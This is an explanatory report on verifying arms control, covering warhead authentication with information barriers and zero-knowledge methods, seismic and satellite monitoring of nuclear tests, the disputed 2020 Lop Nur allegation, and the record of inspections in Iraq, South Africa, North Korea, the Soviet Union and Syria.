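The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem between 1996 and 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while the material was still in a secret form. Their prototypes used the attribute method, measuring a closed container and showing only whether the contents passed tests such as those described above. The two governments never concluded an agreement to use the system.

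The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar collaboration in 2007 to find out how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British specialists playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so a mistake could not reveal a real design. The two countries also developed an information barrier together, so neither had to accept a design it did not understand. Each would still have to confirm that the device used in an inspection matched that design.

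The host can use spare copies to check the inspectors' equipment for tampering. Kowitt and colleagues describe a procedure from Engel and Danagoulian's work in which the inspectors supply n copies of a device and the host takes apart all but two, chosen at random. If the inspectors have tampered with two copies, the chance that the host dismantles neither is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. With ten copies, the host would still miss a single altered one a fifth of the time, so it would have to make sure that one was not enough to steal the secret.

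Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger components are easier to examine. But someone still has to check the software these computers run. Researchers face a similar problem when they want a yes-or-no answer about what AI chips are computing without seeing the model.

### Never measuring the secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. It began as a mathematical technique in cryptography. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston adapted the idea to physical objects, so that no device would record the secret.

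In one scheme, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and reaches a row of detectors behind it. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The pattern of bubbles behind a warhead would reveal its structure, so the host exposes the detectors to neutrons beforehand, out of the inspectors' sight. This gives each detector a preload of just enough bubbles that the neutrons passing through a real warhead will bring it up to an agreed total.

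Here is an invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000 bubbles.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preload for a real warhead | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Bubbles added behind a real warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total for a real warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Bubbles added behind a fake | 300 | 750 | 450 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,000** | **1,150** | **1,000** |

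With a real warhead, the inspectors see about 1,000 bubbles in every detector, the same count they would see with no preload and no object in the beam. They already knew that number, so they learn nothing about the design. With the fake, detector B shows 150 bubbles too many. Random variation in a count of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 32, so an excess that large is very unlikely to be chance.

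Random variation could reveal the secret. If the host could put exactly 700 bubbles into detector A every time, only the 300 added behind the warhead would vary, and inspectors could estimate that number from the spread of repeated totals. But the host makes the preload with neutrons too, so the preload also varies at random, and the total varies as much as it would without an object.

A dishonest host could prepare a second set of detectors to suit the fake, with 700, 250 and 550 bubbles, so that the fake produces a total of 1,000 in every detector. To catch this, the inspectors randomly choose which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. Half the time, they put the false set behind the reference warhead, and detector B shows only 850 bubbles. If they run the test five times with new preloads each time, the chance of exposing the host rises to about 97%.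 Glaser (2015) gives a rounder figure of 95%.

When the sets do not match, the inspectors also see where the fake and the real warhead differ, so a host that cheats risks revealing part of the design it wanted to protect. An honest mistake in preparing the preloads could leak information for the same reason.

### What the laboratory tests showed

The results in the 2014 paper came from calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with seven detectors, using cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. An arrangement identical to the reference produced a uniform count, within the expected random variation. They then tried four fakes. Flipping the pattern left to right, adding a steel cube and removing one all produced obvious differences.

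The fourth fake had an aluminium cube where the reference had a steel one. A genuine object would produce a result at least as uneven about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors who accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would have rejected the fake, but inspectors who insisted on 1% would have passed it. More measurements would help to distinguish the fake from a genuine object. The researchers used one neutron energy, viewed the objects from one direction and used no nuclear material. They showed that the comparison could work, but not how well it would distinguish a warhead from a carefully made copy.

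The researchers also calculated the odds for larger inspections. Suppose a host presents ten objects, including the reference, and inspectors miss a mismatch 10% of the time. A host with false preloads would have up to a 19% chance of escaping detection in one round (1/10 + 9/10 × 0.1). Further rounds would reduce this chance.

Engel and Danagoulian developed another way to keep a measurement from revealing a warhead's design. They put a filter in the beam with the warhead, don't tell the inspectors what it is made of, and use the same filter for the reference and the object under test. Suppose 30% of the neutrons get through. The warhead may have let through 60% and the filter half of those, or the warhead 40% and the filter three-quarters. The inspectors can't tell which, but they can see whether the result changes when the object under test replaces the reference.

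Kowitt and colleagues combined such a filter with an information barrier that contains no digital electronics. The barrier has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test or X-ray. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that might contain secrets. The device counts neutrons in two short periods after each pulse of the beam, one when the arriving neutrons have an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and one when they have an energy that the uranium in the test does not absorb strongly. The ratio of the two counts indicates how much uranium-235 is in the beam, and the second count guards against a fake that absorbs neutrons of every energy.

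The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty. The comparison was easy because the two materials are at opposite ends of the enrichment range. The samples also had simple shapes, and the researchers had no plutonium to test. They did not try a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also did not resolve how to authenticate the detector, cables and neutron source, where someone could tamper with the signal before it reached the 500 parts.

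In a different design, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated measurements can weaken secrecy. The design sends X-rays through the warhead and records a single number each time. One number reveals almost nothing about the warhead's shape, but inspectors have to measure from several directions to catch a fake of the wrong shape. Fichtlscherer and colleagues present a method for reconstructing an object from a limited number of such readings, which they implemented for rotationally symmetric objects. Their analysis leaves out the full design's secret filter, so it does not show that the design is insecure. But it gives the two sides a reason to agree in advance on how many readings inspectors may take.

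None of these instruments shows how many warheads a state has. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a database in which a state could update its warhead declarations in secret while showing that each change follows the treaty's rules. Inspectors would still have to verify that the declarations were correct and complete.

### Managed access

Secrecy is also a problem at sites that contain no nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state where it suspects a violation. The site may be a drug factory with trade secrets or a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

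The convention therefore allows managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the convention, or the substances they break down into. This works much like an information barrier, because inspectors can learn whether those substances are present without learning what else the factory makes.

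A host that gives inspectors less than full access must make every reasonable effort to prove by other means that what it is hiding is unrelated to the suspected violation. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. This delay gives companies time to protect their secrets but also lets violators remove evidence.

Small traces can survive such a clean-up. During FT-34, one team collected a tiny sample of radioactive material from a work area that staff had already cleaned, and analysis revealed classified information. At a chemical plant, similar traces could expose a banned agent even if the host had covered all the machinery. Managed access is easier at a chemical plant than with a warhead because the trade secret is usually separate from the evidence of a violation. The radiation that identifies a warhead also carries information about its design, so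 the host cannot hide the design information without weakening the identification.

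## What can be detected from a distance?

Managed access helps only if inspectors have a right to enter. Without that right, a state has to rely on what leaves a site, such as light, heat, vibration, sound and escaping gas. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence its national technical means, because it can use them without the other side's cooperation. Remote detection is most developed for nuclear tests, because an explosion sends signals through rock, water and air.

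### Images from above

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, enough to show a vehicle, a new fence or a heap of excavated rock. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare echoes from two passes to measure whether the ground has risen or sunk by a few centimetres, for example above a tunnel. Thermal infrared sensors record heat, which can show that a plant is running, but their images are much coarser.

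All of these sensors observe surfaces. A roof hides the activity under it, a closed container hides its contents, and a building can be warm for many reasons. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) describes high-resolution images of North Korea's nuclear test site that revealed a possible tunnel entrance but not the layout of the tunnels behind it.

Analysts learn more by comparing images over time, and commercial satellites let people outside government do this too. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, mentions one such analysis by Renny Babiarz, reported by the New York Times in 2023, that showed new drilling and construction at Lop Nur, China's former nuclear test site. Such work could be preparation for either a nuclear test or permitted experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

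### Rules that protect satellites

A state could defeat satellite monitoring by blinding the satellites or by covering what they would photograph. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Both agreements prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, or using deliberate concealment that impeded them. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so.

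The Soviet Union kept its mobile SS-25 missiles in garages, where satellites could not count them. The INF Treaty let the United States make up to six requests a year to see the launchers at a base of its choice. The Soviet Union then had six hours to open the garage roofs and bring the launchers outside, where they had to stay on view for twelve hours.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined a database of 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* All ten of the database's non-interference clauses and all seven of its bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. One likely reason is that few states had satellites to protect. One exception to the pattern is the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is open to every state. It forbids its members to interfere with one another's national technical means but lets them protect sensitive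 sites unrelated to testing.

### The test-ban network

That treaty is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. It has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) already runs the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations. According to CTBTO (2026), 307 of the planned 337 facilities were operating in February 2026. The stations use four technologies.

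| Stations | What they record | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | Earthquakes and mining blasts also cause them |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the ocean | They add little for an explosion far inland |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | A deeply buried explosion produces very little |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | A sealed tunnel may hold them in |

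Only the radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough chemical explosion produces the same kinds of vibration and sound. They draw air through filters and measure the radiation from what they collect. Some also detect xenon, a fission product that can seep out of a tunnel that traps everything else, because it hardly reacts with rock. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of its isotopes and use weather records to work out where the air came from. They have to do this quickly, because half of the xenon-133 decays about every five days.

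Inspectors can also collect traces themselves and send them to distant laboratories, a technique called environmental sampling. At a nuclear plant, they wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. The laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measures their isotopes. Even a single particle of highly enriched uranium needs explaining if the operator has declared only low enrichment. Inspectors cannot tell from the particle how much material the plant made or when, and it may have arrived on second-hand equipment. They also need permission to get close enough to collect the sample.

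### From a tremor to a yield

A seismic station constantly records vibrations, mostly from wind, waves and traffic. To pick out events, the monitoring system's software compares the average strength of the signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set level (Kitov, 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*). Many stations are arrays of several sensors whose records can be added together. In theory, a 16-sensor array can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor could detect, though the real gain is smaller.

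Setting the detection threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events as plutonium accounting. In his study, Kitov allowed each station about one detection a minute, or 1,440 a day, nearly all of them of no interest. Software discards most of these by keeping only those that match detections at other stations, with arrival times that fit a single place and time of origin. Analysts in Vienna then review the resulting list of events.

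From the strength of the signal, corrected for distance, seismologists calculate a magnitude. A widely used formula converts it into explosive yield Y, in kilotons of TNT, for an explosion in the hard rock of the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

A 1-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 4.45. Each tenfold change in yield changes the magnitude by only 0.75, so a 0.1-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.70. A small error in magnitude therefore causes a large error in estimated yield. If a station's reading is 0.23 too high, the estimated yield doubles.

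The type of rock also affects the magnitude. For explosions in hard rock at the American test site in Nevada, a similar formula has a constant of 3.92 instead of 4.45, so the same bomb appears about half a magnitude smaller. This is partly why India and foreign seismologists disagreed over the yield of a 1998 test. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, says that others applied the Kazakhstan formula and got 12 kilotons, whereas Indian scientists had estimated about 60. He prefers a formula for granite in Nevada and the Sahara, m = 3.93 + 0.89 log₁₀ Y. But for the magnitude that gives 12 kilotons in the Kazakhstan formula, his formula gives only about 31, so the choice of formula explains only part of the gap.

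CTBTO (2026) says that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Kazakhstan formula converts 500 tonnes to a magnitude of 4.2. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The threshold varies by region, and Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's list of events around Lop Nur is fairly complete only above magnitude 4.0. Many real events below that level are missing, even though the list contains more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025.

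Seismologists are much better at detecting explosions near a site where they have already recorded one. Explosions close together produce very similar traces, so software can use the earlier trace as a template to find a weak signal in the noise. Kitov puts the improvement at about a factor of ten. According to a 2020 report that Liang cites, templates from known test sites may let the network detect explosions of a few tons or less. The method helps less if a state tests somewhere new, because the new explosion must be close to the old one, within several kilometres for nearby stations.

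### Earthquake or explosion?

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves, which move the ground at right angles to their path. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the two kinds of wave. They also compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, because an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake of the same magnitude. They can rule out an explosion if the source is deep enough, because no one can place a bomb 50 kilometres underground.

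Seismologists can also compare an event with earlier ones from the same area. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the event's waves resembled those of past earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

These comparisons become unreliable for small events. The surface waves may be too weak to measure, and perhaps only one or two stations record anything, so seismologists cannot determine the event's depth and have data from only one side. An earthquake's waves vary in strength with direction, so from one side it may look like an explosion. In September 2017, a magnitude 3.4 tremor struck North Korea three weeks after its sixth nuclear test. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reported that China's earthquake administration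 suspected an explosion, while a South Korean official thought the tremor was natural. The CTBTO's head considered an explosion unlikely because the tremor resembled an apparent collapse that occurred minutes after the test.

The number of doubtful events also depends on how often the ground shakes. The Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya is in a very quiet region. Ringdal et al. (2002) counted only eight events near the islands but outside the site in more than 20 years, and could check the site itself for anything above about magnitude 2.5. A small tremor stands out more there than around Lop Nur, where earthquakes and mining blasts are more common.

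### Three inspections or seven?

In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that 70 tremors a year remain doubtful and one of them is a secret test. If inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random, three visits have a 4% chance of reaching the test and seven have a 10% chance.

| Doubtful tremors a year | Secret tests among them | Chance with three visits | Chance with seven visits |
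|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 14 | 1 | 21% | 50% |
| 14 | 5 | 77% | 99% |

Reducing the doubtful tremors from 70 to 14 helps more than raising the number of visits from three to seven. The number of secret tests matters even more. Someone worried only about a long series of tests could accept three visits, but someone who thought a single secret test would be dangerous might find seven too few.

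According to War on the Rocks, inspections offered visiting inspectors opportunities for espionage as well as assurance, and the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Compromising on five inspections would therefore not have been enough to produce an agreement. The treaty they signed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side was willing to rely on its own instruments.

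### Hiding an explosion

The 1996 treaty is harder to verify because it bans nuclear explosions of any size. CTBTO (2019) published a statement by a group of senior advisers that all signatories share this "zero-yield" understanding. But Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion, and that the line between a permitted experiment and a tiny explosion is technically difficult to draw. Whatever the definition, tests of less than 500 tonnes are banned but may go unidentified.

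In a 2012 report summarised by Liang, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged that nuclear tests of up to 100 tons could help a state check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones. Tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could let a state work on better designs for the implosion that sets off a warhead.

A state can also make a test look smaller by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy passes into the surrounding rock. The same National Academies report puts the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in other rock at a factor of 20 to 40. A 1-kiloton test could then look like one of 14 to 50 tonnes, well below the network's threshold.

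Muffling a nuclear test in an underground cavity has its own risks. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton test would need a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. If the cavity is a sphere, workers have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock, and satellites may see where they put it. Radioactive material can escape through cracks in hard rock, though thick salt holds it in better. The state also can't be sure beforehand how well the cavity will muffle the explosion.

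### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its activities and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The full speech, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), contains no seismic data or other evidence that an outsider could check.

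Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the US official Christopher Yeaw said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75. He ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast. In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were too far below the 500-tonne level for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

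Floyd's two statements are consistent. The network can record a signal without being able to identify it, and in both statements Floyd gave 500 tonnes as the level above which the network can identify a signal.

The Kazakhstan formula converts magnitude 2.75 to about 5 tonnes of TNT, although it is less certain for explosions this small. If decoupling had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been about 110 to 220 tonnes. A factor of 70 would give 380 tonnes. The signal is therefore compatible with the American claim, but also with a few tonnes of ordinary explosive or a small earthquake.

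This calculation depends partly on the rock at the site, which the experts describe differently. Rodgers and Bermudez call Lop Nur geologically suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang points out that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well.

NORSAR, an independent Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It found the same signal, with strong compressional waves that fit an explosion. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, explained in WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and came from one station. He thought a natural event was still possible.

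Kitov searched the records for 21 to 23 June using templates from 76 earlier events. The software found 30 events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining and other industrial activity. No analyst had yet confirmed the events. The only event on the organisation's reviewed list for 22 June had a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test.

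Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test, because China could have used another part of the site, or a test in an existing tunnel might have left nothing visible outside. They add that American intelligence agencies have far more data, but outsiders cannot check any such data.

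China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington wants an excuse to resume its own tests. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reports that the explosives were in a tunnel with radioactive tracers and that the agency wanted to learn to recognise decoupled tests.

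### What inspectors could find on the ground

If the treaty were in force, any member could request an inspection of a suspicious event. At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve it, and the inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The inspection could last up to 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension.

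Inspectors would start with evidence that fades. Rock around an explosion keeps shifting afterwards, causing small tremors that distant stations may miss. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) estimates that the largest aftershocks of North Korea's tests were about 2.5 magnitudes weaker than the explosions. On that basis, a 500-tonne test would produce aftershocks of no more than about magnitude 1.7, which inspectors could record with portable instruments. They could also test soil gas for radioactive xenon and argon-37, which forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock. Later they could use radar and other instruments to look for a cavity, and drill into it for radioactive debris.

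An inspection could therefore provide strong evidence that an ambiguous tremor was a nuclear explosion. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that there was no explosion, because inspectors could be searching the wrong place. The network's estimated locations for the two 2020 events are about 59 kilometres apart, too far for one inspection area to include both.

None of this is available yet, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Argon-37 loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so if there was a test at Lop Nur in June 2020, practically none of the gas is left. Inspectors could find only the cavity and the longer-lived debris.

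## How well have inspections worked in practice?

No one has yet carried out an inspection under the test-ban treaty, but inspectors have worked under other arrangements for decades. In several countries, a war, a confession or a change of government later exposed what the state really had, so we can compare the inspectors' findings with the truth.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material. It declared mainly fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year, counted the fuel and found it all there. The rules of the time limited them to agreed points in declared buildings, while Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium elsewhere on the same site.

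Iraq turned to uranium enrichment after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981. One of its methods was to send a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as wasteful, so few analysts were watching for it.

The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and gave inspectors access to any site. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. That June, inspectors reached a military camp as trucks were carrying the huge magnets away, and photographed the convoy while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September, inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad and refused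 to give them back, so Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

Even with these powers, inspectors needed four more years to expose Iraq's biological weapons. Their best early evidence was Iraq's import of tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq's hospitals could have used only a small fraction of it. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them and handed over a large store of documents.

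These disclosures also revealed Iraq's August 1990 plan to take highly enriched uranium out of the inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb between two IAEA inspections. The agency would have noticed the missing fuel at its next visit, perhaps months later. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

### A correct finding that governments rejected

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. Iraq claimed that it had no banned weapons left, but the United States and Britain claimed that it still had some. In less than four months, the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, led by Hans Blix, carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites.

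On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. His staff had found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. They had also investigated aluminium tubes that American officials believed were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The evidence suggested that Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets.

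Blix was more cautious. His inspectors had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but they could not account for quantities that Iraq said it had destroyed. They did find missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them.

The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, could go anywhere in the occupied country. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had possessed no such stocks and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

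The inspectors' past record made their findings easier to dismiss. The IAEA had missed a large programme in Iraq before 1991, and Iraq had lied to inspectors for years afterwards. American and British officials also trusted other sources, including an Iraqi defector who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Iraq had made its position worse by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. When inspectors found a gap between what Iraq had made and what it could account for, they had no reliable way to tell whether it had destroyed the missing weapons or hidden them.

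### South Africa's records

South Africa had much better records. It had built six nuclear weapons in secret and began dismantling them in 1990, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its highly enriched uranium to the IAEA but did not mention that some of it came from weapons. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993, about 18 months after inspections began.

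The inspectors had to find out whether the declaration included all the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had ever made. They went through the enrichment plant's operating records, which covered its whole working life. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and a depleted waste. All the uranium-235 fed into the plant must end up in one or the other, so inspectors can calculate the product P from the feed F and the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste:

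P = F × (feed share − waste share) / (product share − waste share).

Suppose a plant makes 90% enriched uranium from 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.40% uranium-235, the plant has made 3.47 kg of product. If the waste contains 0.38%, the plant has made 3.69 kg, about 6% more. For a plant that appears to have made 500 kg, the same difference in the waste would amount to about 32 kg of extra product, which is more than a significant quantity.

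Measurements alone could not rule out that South Africa had hidden enough uranium for a bomb, so the IAEA inspectors checked whether different kinds of evidence agreed. They interviewed staff, compared the dismantling records with the uranium returned from the weapons, and visited the former weapon buildings. South Africa also disabled its unused test shafts in the Kalahari Desert under IAEA supervision. In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

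The work took two years, even though the government wanted inspectors to believe it. The evidence still came largely from people who had kept the programme secret. But a forger would have had to make years of daily records match the remaining uranium, the waste and the memories of many employees.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's declaration failed a similar comparison within months. In May 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the equipment at the Yongbyon nuclear site.

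Inspectors can work out when plutonium was separated. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is 2^(t/14.3) − 1, or about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The samples from Yongbyon had different ages, which pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea's waste also did not match the plutonium that had supposedly come from the same batch.

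The samples proved that the declaration was false, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste from separating plutonium. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection, its closest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made.

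That October, the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze the plants under IAEA monitoring and that questions about its past nuclear work would be settled later. The freeze lasted until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. North Korea left the treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. Baker notes that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the treaty, since North Korea withdrew first, though its withdrawal was procedurally questionable. The inspectors had given more than ten years' warning, but no government or international body had been able to make North Korea answer the questions about its past work.

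### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government was already building Biopreparat, a secret network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

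An anthrax outbreak in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city, but outside scientists could not investigate until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, a pattern that fits an airborne leak but not contaminated meat.

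*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) credits defectors with exposing the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. British and American experts used his information to press for visits and saw four sites in January 1991. Some of the equipment was hard to explain as vaccine research, but their hosts denied any offensive work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Further visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

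Inspectors might not have found the programme either, because a fermenter used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax. But a right to visit would have forced Moscow to maintain a false explanation at every site, with many more chances to make a mistake. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute an American refusal to concern about companies' proprietary information.

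### Syria and the unused challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), far stronger powers. Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, ships had carried these out of the country under international supervision while the civil war continued.

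Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. OPCW staff spent years questioning Syria about gaps, and Syria repeatedly amended its account. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017, more than two years after the declared stock had left the country. According to the Associated Press's *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had reason to believe there were about 100 more.

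Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor invited the inspectors in. In May 2026 they visited undeclared sites they considered a high priority and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in Latamneh in 2017 and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). The new government also detained 18 people connected with the old programme.

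In August, inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 bombs, the first such effort since 2014 according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria's emergencies minister said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) that by November the country had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors could not previously enter.

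Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected Syrian site. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the inspected state cannot refuse one. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection of Syria or any other country.

The risk of finding nothing is probably one reason. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a building in another state holds illegal weapons. The accused state has several days before it must let inspectors in, so the inspectors have only a 40% chance of finding weapons that were there at the start. The inspection would then find nothing 68% of the time. Afterwards, the accusing government should still be about 71% sure that it was right, but the accused state could show the world a clean report.

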